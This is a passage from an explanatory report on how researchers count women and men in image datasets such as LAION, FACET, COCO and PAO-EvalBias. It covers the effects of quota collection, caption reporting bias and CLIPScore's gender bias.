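FACET includes several of the occupations on the LAION list and is a useful comparison because people confirmed the occupation by looking at the picture. Gustafson and colleagues took the images from Segment Anything 1 Billion, a large collection of photographs. They found candidates for each class by matching words in each image's caption and tags. They did not use an image classifier or detector at this stage because its biases could have skewed the selection. Annotators then rejected about 80% of the candidates.

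| Occupation | Women's share in LAION | Women's share in FACET |
|---|---|---|
| Nurse | 89% | a little over 60% |
| Dancer | 81% | 61% |
| Hairdresser | 79% | 20% |
| Teacher | 63% | 40% |
| Student | 63% | 39% |
| Singer | 58% | 30% |
| Painter | 53% | 30% |
| Reporter | 44% | 32% |
| Doctor | 41% | 46% |
| Firefighter ("fireman" in FACET) | 15% | 5% |

Women's share is lower in FACET for nine of the ten occupations, and five of them (hairdresser, teacher, student, singer and painter) switch from leaning towards women to leaning towards men. It is higher only for doctors, by a margin that could be chance. The two rankings of the occupations agree only moderately, with a rank correlation of about 0.5 (1 would mean the same order and 0 no relation).

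Neither sampling error nor labelling errors can explain the largest differences. FACET has 427 hairdressers with a male or female label, giving an interval of 16% to 24%, far below LAION's 75% to 83%. Girrbach and colleagues suspect that about 10% of FACET's gender labels are wrong, but if annotators had mislabelled 10% of each gender, a true share of 79% would still appear as 73%.

Differences in what the categories mean probably explain part of the gap. An annotator would label a barber cutting a man's hair as a hairdresser, but the alt text would more likely say "barber", and a search for "hairdresser" would miss the picture. "Painter" can mean an artist or someone who paints houses. Stock photography is another possible cause. One of the LAION captions that Seshadri and colleagues quote describes a smiling young female mechanic inspecting a car part. If companies that sell pictures of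 people at work favour women as models, that would raise women's share in LAION. Nobody has tested this, and it would not explain why the gap is reversed for doctors.

FACET's most lopsided jobs skew more heavily male than any job on the LAION list. Women are 1.7% of electricians (7 of 422), 3% of carpenters (7 of 237), 4% of repairmen and 5% of soldiers. Because there are only seven women each among the electricians and carpenters, a few wrong labels would change those percentages a lot, but not enough to make either job look balanced.

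Missing labels are a bigger concern for people in protective clothing. Of the 933 firefighters in FACET, 225 (24%) have no gender label because the annotators could not tell their gender. The published 5% share of women leaves them out. Even if all 225 were women, women would make up only 28% of firefighters, which is still a minority but several times the published share.

### Everyone in the dataset

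Lists of occupations reflect the choices of whoever wrote them. Girrbach and colleagues avoided this in 2025 by labelling everyone in the LAION-400M dataset. Of the people detected, 42% were men and 35% were women. The imbalance is smaller, but still present, among images that show only women or only men.

The same classifiers detected 12.4 million people in 4.2 million images from CC12M, another web dataset. CC12M has more people per image and more images showing both women and men, but its gender mix is similar, so the LAION-400M result is not specific to one dataset. However, any consistent error in the classifiers would affect both sets of labels.

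Comparisons of overall gender balance can mislead when datasets leave different proportions of people unlabelled. Among people labelled as men or women, women make up 36% in Google Conceptual Captions and 33% in COCO, so Google Conceptual Captions is slightly more balanced by this measure. Garcia and colleagues conclude that it is less balanced because its gap between men and women is 28.5 percentage points, compared with 23.7 in COCO. But nearly 29% of the people in the COCO data have neither label, compared with about 1% in Google Conceptual Captions, and this shrinks COCO's gap.

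Girrbach and colleagues also used PMI to rank the topics that were unusually common in descriptions of each group, defined by gender and perceived race or ethnicity, without starting from a list of jobs. Sports such as hockey, soccer and martial arts appeared more often among the top topics for men, while culture, archaeology and traditional music appeared more often among those for women. Auto racing and management ranked high for White men, and beauty pageants, pregnancy and flowers ranked high for White women.

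Some of the topics are hard to believe. Volcanic eruptions ranked high for Black women, and the researchers could not explain why. Surfing ranked high for White women, although surfboards are among COCO's most male-leaning objects. The two surfing results can both be true, because a group can have a high PMI without being the majority. Still, the topics are more useful for choosing what to count than for measuring imbalance.

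The direction is much clearer for crime-related words. Girrbach and colleagues checked 59 of them one by one, and all except "felony" lean towards men. Most of the 42 personality traits they checked also lean towards men.

Girrbach and colleagues share their gender labels with researchers who request them and accept their terms. Researchers can combine the labels with the alt text to calculate the proportion of women for any occupation in LAION-400M, using every matching image instead of a sample of 500.

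Newer collections also include AI-generated images. *HumanCentric-Scenes-AI* (2026) describes a dataset with 128 AI-generated portraits, one of a woman and one of a man for each of 64 occupations. Before making them, the researchers gave the image generator Midjourney two prompts for each of 67 occupations without specifying a gender. Men appeared in 73.9% of the 134 images. The share was 82.1% when the prompt named the occupation and 65.7% when it described the role.

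Those percentages describe Midjourney's output, not base rates for photographs, and they can't be used to rank occupations because there is only one image per occupation for each kind of prompt. They do suggest that if a developer filled out a training set with generated portraits and left gender unspecified, most of the added workers would be men.

### Which patterns recur

The most consistent pattern is that more concepts lean towards men than towards women, as with imSitu's verbs, COCO's objects and the LAION occupations. In FACET, men outnumber women in more than 40 of the 52 classes, while women are the majority among nurses, dancers, gymnasts and cheerleaders. The exact proportions don't generalize from one dataset to another because they depend on the size of each dataset's male majority and the choice of concepts.

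Images of work with vehicles, machines and tools show more men than women wherever researchers have counted. Driving is among the most male-leaning verbs in imSitu, and women are 18% of mechanics in LAION. In FACET, they are 27% of motorcyclists and 8% of machinists. Women are also a minority of musicians, at 23% in LAION, and in FACET they are 7% of guitarists and trumpeters, 14% of flautists and 18% of drummers.

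Nursing and dancing lean towards women in both LAION and FACET, though by very different amounts. Activities to do with appearance also lean towards women, but less consistently. Filling in eyebrows is mostly female in Kinetics, and posing is twice as common among women in Google Conceptual Captions, but hairdressing leans in opposite directions in LAION and FACET.

Domestic work is harder to compare because the collections rarely count the same thing. In imSitu, washing and cooking lean towards women. In LAION, housekeepers also lean towards women, but cooks, chefs and janitors lean towards men. The difference between paid and unpaid work may explain part of this, but housekeepers are paid too. The gender imbalance for one cooking or cleaning term therefore doesn't reliably predict the imbalance for another.

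## What do the counts mean when images were searched for by gender?

In PAO-EvalBias, "police officer" has 241 images of women and 230 of men, while "police" has 151 of women and 984 of men. Women's share is 51% in one row and 13% in the other, for the same job, because of how the images were collected. Most rows come from quota collection, which means searching for images of women and of men for each concept and gathering a fixed number of each. A few rows have another origin, and the table doesn't mark them.

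### Three sources in one table

Qiu and colleagues used captions such as "a woman who is a porter" as queries to retrieve their 250 images per cell from Bing, Google Image Search and the stock photo library Pexels. Annotators deleted duplicates as well as the pictures that did not fit. Two annotators judged the same 100 images and agreed closely (Cohen's kappa was 0.917, where 1 is perfect agreement), so only one person checked each remaining image.

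The team then added pictures from COCO and from VL-Bias, a dataset of about 24,000 images covering 52 activities and 13 occupations. Zhang, Wang and Sang built VL-Bias to test models for gender bias (*Counterfactually Measuring and Eliminating Social Bias in Vision-Language Pre-training Models*, 2022). They downloaded some pictures from the internet and took others from existing datasets, including COCO and a Flickr collection. They labelled the gender and the activity or occupation in each picture, and removed pictures where these were unclear. They do not mention a target number of pictures for each gender.

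A row in PAO-EvalBias can therefore hold searched images, added images or both, and the published counts do not separate them. The last column below is an inference from the size of each count and the concepts each source covers.

| Concept | Women | Men | Women's share | Probable source |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Porter | 6 | 188 | 3% | Searches |
| Mechanic | 40 | 620 | 6% | VL-Bias |
| Police | 151 | 984 | 13% | VL-Bias |
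| Footballer | 133 | 522 | 20% | VL-Bias |
| Soldier | 308 | 815 | 27% | Searches and VL-Bias |
| Engineer | 313 | 788 | 28% | Searches and VL-Bias |
| Riding | 317 | 691 | 31% | Searches and added images |
| Jumping | 341 | 741 | 32% | Searches and added images |
| Standing | 1,230 | 2,558 | 32% | Searches and added images |
| Police officer | 241 | 230 | 51% | Searches |
| Plumber | 231 | 220 | 51% | Searches |
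| Trucker | 217 | 119 | 65% | Searches |
| Nurse | 595 | 260 | 70% | Searches and VL-Bias |

The tables list 90 professions, not 88, and their rows sum to 98,203 images, about 6,000 more than the 92,049 in the paper. The project's repository gives a third figure, 91,640. Some images may count towards more than one concept, but Qiu and colleagues do not explain the differences.

### Why a quota hides the base rate

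Suppose a search returns 250 pictures for each gender, and annotators keep a fraction *k* of them. Call this fraction the *search yield*. The women's share is then

women's share = 250 × k(women) ÷ (250 × k(women) + 250 × k(men)) = k(women) ÷ (k(women) + k(men))

The 250s cancel, and the formula doesn't include the number of pictures of women and men on the web. For plumbers, annotators kept 92% of the images of women and 88% of the images of men, so women's share is 51%. If women had appeared in only one in 50 plumber photographs online but the yields had been the same, the counts would still be 231 women and 220 men, provided the search engines could find enough photographs of women.

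Counts made with a quota can differ greatly from counts made without one. PAO-EvalBias has 236 women and 226 men as electricians, whereas women are under 2% of the electricians in FACET. The object counts are even odder if taken at face value. Women outnumber men among people with ties (242 to 236), and there are as many women as men with guns (240 each).

The direction of the small imbalances means little either. VL-Bias does not cover 77 of the listed professions, so their counts come mainly from searches. Women outnumber men in 48 of these and men outnumber women in 27, with two ties. In counts made without quotas, more occupations usually lean towards men. The 77 rows show that annotators kept slightly more of the pictures returned by searches for women. They are not base rates, so they don't show that most jobs are pictured mainly with women.

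Truckers are a stronger example of this. Annotators kept 217 pictures from the search for women and only 119 from the search for men, although truck driving is not usually thought of as a women's job. Nobody recorded why so many pictures from the men's search were rejected. Some may have shown trucks with no visible driver, but the women's search would probably have returned such pictures too.

### What a shortfall can tell

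A low yield can have causes other than rarity. The searches for animators produced only 37 usable pictures of women and 25 of men, out of 250 each, although men are not scarce among animators. A photograph of someone at a computer doesn't show whether that person draws cartoons, so an annotator has little reason to accept it. The same problem probably lowered the counts for comic book writers (62 women, 109 men) and lexicographers (106 women, 177 men).

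For porters, only the search for women fell short. Annotators kept 188 of the images of men (75%), so porters are recognisable enough in photographs, but they kept only 6 of the images of women (2%). Both searches used the same word and checking procedure, so usable pictures of women porters were probably hard to find with these engines. However, "porter" is also a surname, and the search for women may have returned women called Porter. The published counts are not enough to distinguish between these explanations.

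Puppeteers have a similar gap, with 42 women and 190 men. Among the objects, bacon stands out, with 130 women and 46 men. Both counts fall short, but the shortfall is much larger for men. These counts are weak evidence that women are photographed with bacon about three times as often as men.

A search that nearly fills its quota shows that at least as many suitable pictures exist as it found, which could be true whether the base rate is 5%, 50% or 95%. A search that finds almost nothing suggests that suitable pictures are scarce, but only among those the engine ranked highly for that wording. To get something like a base rate, a researcher would have to search for "porter" with no gender word, take a random sample of the results and count the women and men in it.

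### "Police officer" and "police"

The two police rows make a good test because they cover the same job in the same dataset. The "police officer" row looks like an ordinary quota. Both counts are just under 250, with yields of 96% for women and 92% for men.

The "police" row cannot be a quota of that kind, because 984 men is nearly four times the target of 250. The concept lists suggest that the row came from VL-Bias. Qiu and colleagues took their professions partly from *DALL-Eval* (Cho, Zala and Bansal, 2022), a test of image generators whose prompts include "police officer", "porter", "plumber" and "trucker" but not "police", "footballer" or "mechanic". The last three are among the 13 occupations that Zhang and colleagues list for VL-Bias, along with athlete, chef, doctor, engineer, farmer, judge, nurse, pilot, runner and soldier. Every profession with a count far above 250 is on that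 list.

The totals fit this account. PAO-EvalBias has 14,502 images for the 13 occupations, and VL-Bias has about 11,000, which leaves roughly 3,500 for the searches. The other 77 professions average 194 images for each gender. At that rate, 3,500 images would cover both genders of nine professions. Nine of the 13 occupations appear in *DALL-Eval*'s list, all except police, footballer, mechanic and runner.

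The match is this close partly by luck, because 11,000 is a rounded figure and annotators removed duplicates. Qiu and colleagues also used at least one other list of concepts, so they may have searched for some of the four. Still, the simplest explanation for the 40 women mechanics is that VL-Bias contained few of them, rather than that a search for 250 fell 210 short.

Neither police row gives the share of women in photographs of police on the web. The 51% reflects a target. The 13% comes closer to a real count, because VL-Bias apparently had no such target, but it describes only the images that Zhang and colleagues collected, and they do not say what they searched for. For mechanics, the 6% can be compared with LAION, where women's share is 18%. Both collections show mostly men, but the figures differ too much for either to be used in place of the other.

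### Rows that mix two sources

When a row combines searched and added images, its women's share is a weighted average:

share in the row = w × share among searched images + (1 − w) × share among added images

Here *w* is the fraction of the row that came from searches. The quota pushes the searched part towards 50%, so mixing usually makes an imbalanced source look more balanced than it was.

The row for engineers has 313 women and 788 men, or 28% women. If the searches for women and for men each supplied 194 pictures, the average for the other professions, subtracting them leaves 119 women and 594 men in the added part, or 17% women. Under the same assumption, the women's share falls from 27% to about 16% for soldiers and rises from 70% to 86% for nurses.

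These figures are illustrations and do not correct the counts. Between 0 and 250 pictures per cell could have come from the searches, so women's share among the added engineers could be anywhere from 7% to 37%. For nurses, the range is 57% to 98%. Only a file that records the source of each picture could narrow these ranges.

The range is much narrower for "standing" because the added images far outnumber the quota. At least 980 of the women and 2,308 of the men came from outside the searches, and women's share among the added images must lie between 28% and 35%. But the added images come partly from COCO, where women's share is about 28% overall. The row may therefore reflect COCO's male majority much more than any gender difference in standing. The same could be true of jumping and riding, though the added part of those rows is smaller and harder to estimate.

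### What the images were for

Qiu and colleagues needed the pictures to test CLIPScore, a caption score based on CLIP. Each picture comes with a good caption and a bad caption, which differ only in the gender word. For a picture of a woman dentist, CLIPScore should rate "a woman who is a dentist" above "a man who is a dentist". Its accuracy for one cell is

accuracy = images where the good caption scores higher ÷ all images in the cell

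A concept counts as biased if accuracy for women differs from accuracy for men by more than chance would readily explain (p < 0.05, using bootstrapping). The test doesn't use the ratio of women to men, but it requires enough pictures of each to estimate both accuracies, which is the reason for the quota.

CLIPScore was biased on 51.76% of professions, 61.54% of activities and 51.28% of objects. The overall figure of 54.86% is the plain average of those three, and pooling all the concepts gives about 54.5%. With a threshold of 0.05, chance alone would flag about one concept in 20, far too few to explain these results. The percentages do not measure the size of the bias, since a concept is flagged whether the two accuracies differ by 5 points or by 50.

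The direction of the bias is often unrelated to the counts. CLIPScore was more accurate on pictures of men for plumbers and electricians, whose rows have almost equal numbers of men and women. For soldiers and judges, whose rows have many more men, it was more accurate on pictures of women. It was also more accurate on pictures of women with guns, cigars and beer, so the bias doesn't consistently follow stereotypes either.

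Five older metrics showed no bias on any concept. They compare a caption's words with those of a reference caption, and here the reference always contained the correct gender word, so the good caption was certain to score higher. Adding one of these metrics, CIDEr, to CLIPScore also removed the measured bias, for much the same reason. But this requires a reliable reference caption for every picture, and CLIPScore is attractive mainly because it doesn't need one.

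A biased score can affect models trained with it. When Qiu and colleagues used CLIPScore as the reward for training a captioning model called FIBER, the model's rate of gender errors on PAO-EvalBias rose from 6.3% to 6.8%. The increase is small, but a developer who tracked only CLIPScore would have missed it because the score improved.

Later work supports the finding that CLIPScore responds to gender when it shouldn't. *Bias Begets Bias* (2024) scored pictures of medical professionals against the single words "doctor" and "nurse". Pictures of men scored 0.02 higher on average than pictures of women for "doctor" and 0.061 lower for "nurse".

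Newer captioning models still have this problem. In *Gender Bias in Vision-Language In-Context Learning*, Xiang, Nakashima and Garcia (2026) gave six models a few example pictures with captions before each task. When the examples showed only one gender, the models generally made more errors on the other, but standard caption scores, including CLIPScore, stayed stable. In *Do Image-Text Metrics Respect Semantic Invariances?*, Agarwal, Patel and colleagues (2026) found a related fault with words about culture. On pictures of ordinary objects, adding "African" to a caption lowered CLIPScore by about 7%, while adding "American" or "European" raised it by about 1%.

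The exact percentage of biased concepts may be unreliable because the pictures of women and men in PAO-EvalBias came from separate searches, so they may differ in background, colour or pose as well as gender. Hirota (2025) found in *Bias in Gender Bias Benchmarks* that such features can strongly influence measured bias. Some of the accuracy gaps could therefore come from the settings that a search engine associates with women or men. Swapping the gender word in the caption does not solve this, because the comparison between women and men still uses different pictures.

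### The check without the most lopsided concepts

Qiu and colleagues repeated the analysis after removing 15 concepts with unequal counts. These were ten professions (chef, engineer, judge, soldier, doctor, nurse, pilot, porter, puppeteer and mechanic), four activities (jumping, riding, sitting and standing) and one object (bacon). The overall figure fell from 54.86% to 50.86%.

The team says it aims to exclude imbalanced concepts, but it kept police (13% women) and footballer (20% women). Both are more lopsided than engineer, soldier or doctor, which it removed, and the paper gives no cutoff that would explain the choice. The check therefore addresses most of the problem but not all of it.

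The new percentages also seem to contain an arithmetic error. For activities, the figure is 53.85%, or 28 out of 52, but removing four activities leaves 48. For objects, it is 48.72%, or 19 out of 39, but removing one leaves 38. The calculation appears to exclude the removed concepts from the count of biased concepts but not from the total. With the smaller totals, the figures would be 58.3% for activities and 50% for objects, closer to the original results of 61.54% and 51.28%.

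If that reading is right, the unequal counts matter less to the CLIPScore result than the published check implies. Removing police and footballer too could hardly change the result, since they are only two of nearly 90 professions. Their absence from the removal list matters more to anyone who uses that list to identify rows with unequal counts.

### How to read a table like this

The same precautions apply to any table of images by gender and concept.

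1. Look for a gender word in the search query. If the collectors searched for "a woman who is a plumber", the plumber row is not a base rate, however many images it has.
2. Compare each count with the target. Two counts close to the target show that the quota worked. One count far below it is a reason to look at the rejected pictures before concluding that such people are rare.
3. Treat a count well above the target as a sign of another source. A slight excess may mean little. PAO-EvalBias has 256 women flight attendants, for example, although VL-Bias does not cover that job.
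4. Look for near-synonyms in the same table. A large gap between two names for one job, as with the police, often reveals a difference in collection that the table doesn't mention.
5. Check which part of the dataset the counts describe. From one set of COCO images, Xiang and colleagues drew a pool of examples with 267 women and 538 men, which kept the original gender mix, and a test set with 1,065 of each. Only the first says anything about COCO's balance.
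6. Ask for counts by source when a row mixes several. If nobody kept them, give the range of possible shares instead of the share in the row.

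## How well do captions say who is in the picture?

Captions distort a gender count because writers mention gender more often for some people than for others and sometimes get it wrong. When writers leave gender out more often for men than for women, or the reverse, the women's share among the remaining captions changes. Seshadri and colleagues found gender information in the alt text of 68% of LAION's images of women mechanics but only 30% of its images of men mechanics.

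Each of those percentages is a *marking rate*, the fraction of images of women (or of men) whose caption states the gender.

### Who gets marked in alt text

On average, 59.5% of the captions for Seshadri and colleagues' 62 occupations contain gender information. This includes first names as well as gender words and pronouns, so "Jo Anne Young Art Teacher" could count. A search for gender words alone would find fewer such captions, so the share found with one detection method can't be used to correct counts made with another.

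As Seshadri and colleagues expected, captions also tended to mention a woman's gender less often in occupations where women are common. The correlation between an occupation's share of women and the percentage of captions with a female marker was −0.458, a moderate relationship that accounts for about a fifth of the variation between occupations. They give no matching figure for men, so it is unclear whether captions mention the gender of male nurses as often as that of female mechanics.

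When alt text states a gender, it is usually right. Seshadri and colleagues used the captions as prompts for Stable Diffusion. When a caption included gender information, the perceived gender of the generated person matched that of the person in the original photograph 98.41% of the time. There would have been more mismatches if the captions had often stated the wrong gender.

### Correcting a caption count

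The mechanics show how much unequal marking can matter. Women's share of the images is 17.6%, or 88 of 500. Applying the two marking rates gives these approximate counts:

| Mechanics in LAION | Women | Men | Women's share |
|---|---|---|---|
| All images | 88 | 412 | 17.6% |
| Caption states the gender | 60 | 124 | 33% |
| Caption does not | 28 | 288 | 9% |

Counting only the marked captions would give nearly twice the true share of women, while looking only at images with unmarked captions would give about half the true share.

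The same calculation works for any concept. Let *p* be the true women's share, *w* the marking rate for women and *m* the marking rate for men. Marked images of women make up *p·w* of all the images, and marked images of men make up (1 − *p*)·*m*, so:

caption share = p·w ÷ (p·w + (1 − p)·m)

For mechanics, this is 0.176 × 0.68 ÷ (0.176 × 0.68 + 0.824 × 0.30), or 0.33. Replacing *w* and *m* with 1 − *w* and 1 − *m* gives the share among unmarked captions.

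The formula is simpler in terms of ratios. The ratio of women to men in the captions equals the ratio in the images multiplied by *w*/*m*. Only the ratio of the two marking rates matters, so captions that rarely mention gender can still give the right share if they mention it at the same rate for women and men. For mechanics, *w*/*m* is 2.27.

To go from a caption share *c* back to the true share, divide by *w*/*m* instead of multiplying:

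p = c·m ÷ (c·m + (1 − c)·w)

With *c* = 0.326, *w* = 0.68 and *m* = 0.30, the result is 0.176 again.

The accuracy of the corrected share depends on the accuracy of the marking rates. If the rates for mechanics come from the sample of 500, the rate for women is based on about 88 images and has a 95% interval of roughly 58% to 77%. The rate for men has a 95% interval of 26% to 35%. Combining the extremes of the two intervals gives a corrected share between 14% and 22%, even if the caption share is exact.

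Measuring *w* and *m* also requires a sample of images with gender labels that don't come from the captions. If that sample is random, it gives the women's share directly. The correction is more useful when someone has captions for a much larger collection but can no longer open most of the images, as happens when web links stop working. Using rates from another occupation is risky because marking varies between occupations.

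If captions mention gender more often for whichever gender is less common in a job, caption counts make lopsided jobs look more balanced. As a hypothetical example, suppose writers mentioned gender for 68% of male nurses and 30% of female nurses, the reverse of the rates for mechanics. Women's true share of 89% would then appear as 78% in the captions.

The numbers for engineers need more care because Seshadri and colleagues report women's share as 25% in their opening figure and 20.6% in their full table. In the opening figure, women are 40% of engineers with marked captions and 10% of those with unmarked ones. These average 25% only if half the captions are marked, which gives marking rates of 80% for women and 40% for men. If the overall share is 20.6%, the same 40% and 10% imply marking rates of about 69% and 27%. Women engineers are at least twice as likely as men to have a marked caption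 in both cases, but a correction would use a *w*/*m* of 2.0 with the 25% share and 2.6 with the 20.6% share.

### Why writers mention gender

Unequal marking is an example of *reporting bias*, the tendency to mention some visible things and leave out others. *Seeing through the Human Reporting Bias* (Misra, Zitnick and colleagues, 2015) gives the example of bananas, which people rarely describe as yellow because most bananas are. The team compared COCO's captions with its object labels for 73 kinds of object. Captions mentioned the kind they left out most often only about half as often as it appeared.

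Their model separates what is in a picture from what people choose to mention:

P(mentioned) = P(mentioned | present) × P(present) + P(mentioned | absent) × P(absent)

P(mentioned | present) is the probability that a caption mentions something, given that it is in the picture. When that thing is a person's gender, this probability is the marking rate. P(mentioned | absent) is the probability that a caption mentions something, given that it is not in the picture, such as "man" when the picture has no man. Misra and colleagues trained a network to estimate presence and mention separately, which made it better at predicting 1,000 common caption words (mean average precision rose from 34.0 to 36.3 out of 100). They studied reporting bias in general and did not measure it for gender.

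Van Miltenburg (2016), in *Stereotyping and Bias in the Flickr30K Dataset*, applies the idea to people, using about 30,000 photographs with five crowd-written descriptions each. Van Miltenburg cites earlier research showing that people mention sex more often when it doesn't fit the traditional role, as in "female surgeon" or "male nurse", but counts mentions of ethnicity instead. Captions alone don't show how often writers left ethnicity out, so van Miltenburg sorted by hand all 697 pictures with "baby" in a description. Writers mentioned ethnicity for 5 of the 504 white babies, 3 of the 66 Asian babies and 4 of the 36 Black babies.

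Those numbers are very small, but COCO has the same pattern. *Understanding and Evaluating Racial Biases in Image Captioning* (Zhao, Wang and Russakovsky, 2021) estimates that COCO's caption writers used racial terms for 0.03% of people who appeared white and 0.54% of people who appeared Black.

The mechanics' marking rates have two possible explanations. Writers may mention gender when it is unusual for the job, or they may mention it more for women whatever the job. Across occupations, writers mention women's gender less often where women are more common, which supports the first explanation. Experiments in which people name what they see give some support to the second.

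In *Run Like a Girl!*, Harrison, Gualdoni and Boleda (2023) used ManyNames, a dataset in which about 36 people each gave one name to the same object or person. They selected pictures that some people had given a sports name, such as "surfer", and others a gendered name, such as "woman". Sports names made up 46% of the answers for 1,219 pictures of men and boys and 35% for 527 pictures of women and girls. The rest were gendered.

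These naming rates affect whether a search finds the activity as well as the gender. Women and girls are 30% of the people in those pictures. Weighted by the naming rates, they would make up about 34% of the gendered answers but only 25% of the sports names. A search for "surfer" or "tennis player" would therefore miss a larger share of the women than of the men. The effect on a caption count may be smaller, because captions are longer than one word and can give both gender and sport, as in "a woman surfing".

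Sports pictures can't show which explanation is right, because women are also the minority in them. Goh, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Gender bias in visual categorization*, tested roles with little link to gender, such as tourist and pedestrian. Each participant saw one woman and one man among pictures of objects, and named any category that fitted. Participants were more likely to name the woman by her gender than the man by his. This happened with celebrities, stock photographs of strangers and AI-generated pairs designed to be identical except for gender.

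The AI-generated pairs are the most convincing evidence, because differences in pose or clothing can't easily explain the result. However, the conference abstract doesn't report the size of the effect, and naming a picture in an experiment is different from writing alt text. Still, women pedestrians are common, so surprise alone is unlikely to explain why people mention their gender. People probably mention women's gender more in general, and even more when a woman's job is unusual.

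### Five writers for each photograph

COCO has five captions per image, which can show how often caption writers disagree. In the master's thesis *Exposing and Correcting the Gender Bias in Image Captioning Datasets and Models*, Bhargava (2019) counted images whose captions all describe one person and each refer to that person with a male word, a female word or a neutral word such as "person".

| Captions for the image | Men | Women | Men to women |
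|---|---|---|---|
| Five gendered | 5,058 | 3,012 | 1.7:1 |
| Four gendered, one neutral | 3,199 | 1,345 | 2.4:1 |
| Both groups together | 8,257 | 4,357 | 1.9:1 |

Counting only images with five gendered captions gives a ratio of men to women of 1.7:1. Allowing one neutral caption raises it to 1.9:1, because images of men are more likely to have one. This difference between men and women is far larger than chance would produce (a chi-squared statistic of 76 with one degree of freedom). For images of groups of men or women, Bhargava found a difference in the same direction, but it could be due to chance (p = 0.06).

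A rough model shows why the rule matters. Suppose each writer independently uses a gendered word with probability *q*. The ratio of images with four gendered captions to images with five should then be 5(1 − *q*)/*q*. Solving for *q* gives 0.89 for men and 0.92 for women. This per-caption gap is much smaller than the one for mechanics in LAION.

Requiring all five captions to be gendered magnifies the gap. If the writers' choices were independent, the rule would keep *q*⁵ of the images, which is 55% for men and 65% for women. Dividing the counts by those fractions suggests about 9,200 images of men and 4,600 of women, a ratio of 2.0:1. The choices aren't independent, because some people's gender is much harder to see than others', so this estimate is only a guide. In other datasets with several captions per image, a small difference in marking will also affect the result more when more captions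 must state a gender.

### Contradictions and guesses

Bhargava also found 615 images in which at least one writer called the person male and at least one called the same person female. When four writers agree and the fifth disagrees, the four are probably right. On that assumption, 77 women were called a man once, and 47 men were called a woman once.

The gap is wider in percentage terms because COCO has fewer women than men. Among images with at least four captions that agree on a gender, the conflict affects 1.7% of the women and 0.6% of the men. The gap also appears among images with three matching gendered captions and one neutral one, where the remaining writer chose the opposite gender for 4.3% of probable women and 2.4% of probable men.

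Bhargava suggests that writers mistake women for men more often because they see more men in the dataset. Or they may expect men in certain scenes, whatever the dataset contains. The counts can't distinguish between these explanations, and they miss images in which all five writers made the same mistake. The errors are too few to change COCO's overall ratio much, but they could change the ratio more for a concept with few women.

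A larger problem may be that caption writers agree on a person's gender when the image doesn't show it. In one COCO photograph, a blurred figure does a wheelie on a motorcycle. Three of the five writers mention a man, although Bhargava sees nothing in the image to show the person's gender. In another, three writers call a person asleep under a blanket a woman or a girl. Burns, Hendricks and colleagues noticed the same habit with snowboarders whose gender isn't visible (*Women also Snowboard*, 2018).

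These guesses follow the stereotype, so they cancel out less than random mistakes would. In a set of 100 photographs of surfers, suppose 80 are clear and 20 are too distant to judge. If 16 of the clear ones show women, women's share of those is 20%. If the caption writers call every distant surfer a man, women's share of all 100 is only 16%, and someone counting from the captions can't tell why it fell.

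Nobody has measured how common such guesses are in all of COCO. Bhargava's impression is that writers guess "man" more often than "woman", but the thesis gives no count because the unclear images are hard to isolate. In a partial check by Tang and colleagues, three people reviewed 400 of the team's caption-based labels for images of one person and judged 92% of the "women" labels and 95% of the "men" labels correct. With 200 images of each, the difference could be due to chance.

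### Is COCO 2:1 or 3:1?

Several papers state that COCO has three images of men for every image of a woman. Burns and colleagues say the ratio is "roughly" that, and Tang and colleagues repeat the figure. Burns and colleagues' ratio is for images labelled with the rule from *Men Also Like Shopping*, which labels an image as showing a man if at least one caption has "man" and none has "woman". The figure is rounded up quite a lot. Wang and Russakovsky used the same kind of labels and found that women's share was 29%, or a ratio of 2.4:1, and Smith and colleagues' longer word list gives 2.6:1.

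Those ratios are still higher than Bhargava's, partly because captions of women are more consistently gendered, so Bhargava's strict rule favours them. The looser rule probably also raises the ratios by admitting pictures in which only one writer guessed "man" and the others wrote "person". It also admits pictures of several people.

Labels based on the pictures provide a better check. Zhao, Wang and Russakovsky selected every person whose bounding box covered at least 5,500 pixels in the 40,504 images of COCO's 2014 validation set. This left 28,315 people in 15,762 images. Three crowd workers judged each person's gender and could answer "unsure".

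The majority label was male for 47.4% of the people and female for 23.7%, a 2:1 ratio. Another 26.6% were labeled "unsure", and the workers reached no consensus on 2.2%. The researchers gave each image the label of its largest person, unless someone of the other gender was more than half that size. By this rule, 47.4% of images show men and 21.0% show women.

| Source of the gender labels | Men to women | Women's share |
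|---|---|---|
| Five gendered captions, Bhargava | 1.7:1 | 37% |
| Four or five gendered captions, Bhargava | 1.9:1 | 35% |
| Workers' labels for people, Zhao, Wang and Russakovsky | 2.0:1 | 33% |
| Workers' labels for images, Zhao, Wang and Russakovsky | 2.3:1 | 31% |
| Gender words for one gender in any caption, Smith and colleagues | 2.6:1 | 28% |

The rows cover different parts of COCO, so some variation is expected. For images, 2.3:1 is the most defensible figure, though it applies only to people who appear large enough to judge. The workers' labels aren't perfect either, with contradictions most common for children, people with hidden faces and people whose looks went against gender stereotypes, such as women with short hair. The workers also saw the surrounding scene, which could have influenced their labels.

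Zhao, Wang and Russakovsky compared their workers' labels with the caption-based labels from *Men Also Like Shopping* for 5,413 images. The two sets of labels agreed on 66.3% of the images and gave opposite genders for 1.4%. The workers did not reliably identify a single gender in the other 32.3%, for example because the person was too small or the image showed both women and men.

When both methods give a gender, they agree 98% of the time. Captions rarely call a clearly visible woman a man. Their main fault is giving a gender to pictures that don't support one, which affects nearly a third of the labels.

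The comparison also suggests that captions often leave gender out, though it probably exaggerates how often. Workers gave a gender to 10,780 images, and the caption-based labels were right for only 3,591 of these. But the 5,413 caption-based labels cover 13% of the validation set, whereas Smith and colleagues' rule labelled 36% of COCO's training images, so much of the shortfall may come from how the earlier study chose its images.

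Zhao, Wang and Russakovsky tried to improve the caption rule by using eight words per gender, requiring more captions to mention gender and keeping only images in which a person appeared large enough. With these changes, the rule labelled more images correctly and its accuracy rose, but every version was still inaccurate, incomplete or both.

### Captions written by models

Replacing human captions with machine ones changes both kinds of error. In 2021, Tang and colleagues tested 11 versions of early captioning models on 500 images of women and 500 of men, chosen so that each type of object appeared about equally often with women and men. On average, the models described 16.7% of the women as men and 7.7% of the men as women.

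Errors like these would bias a count even when the images are balanced. Att2in, a fairly typical model, described 61.5% of women as women and 16.3% as men, and used neutral words for the rest. It described 70.2% of men as men and 6.5% as women. For a set that is half women, counting its captions would give a women's share of (61.5 + 6.5) ÷ (61.5 + 6.5 + 70.2 + 16.3), or 44%.

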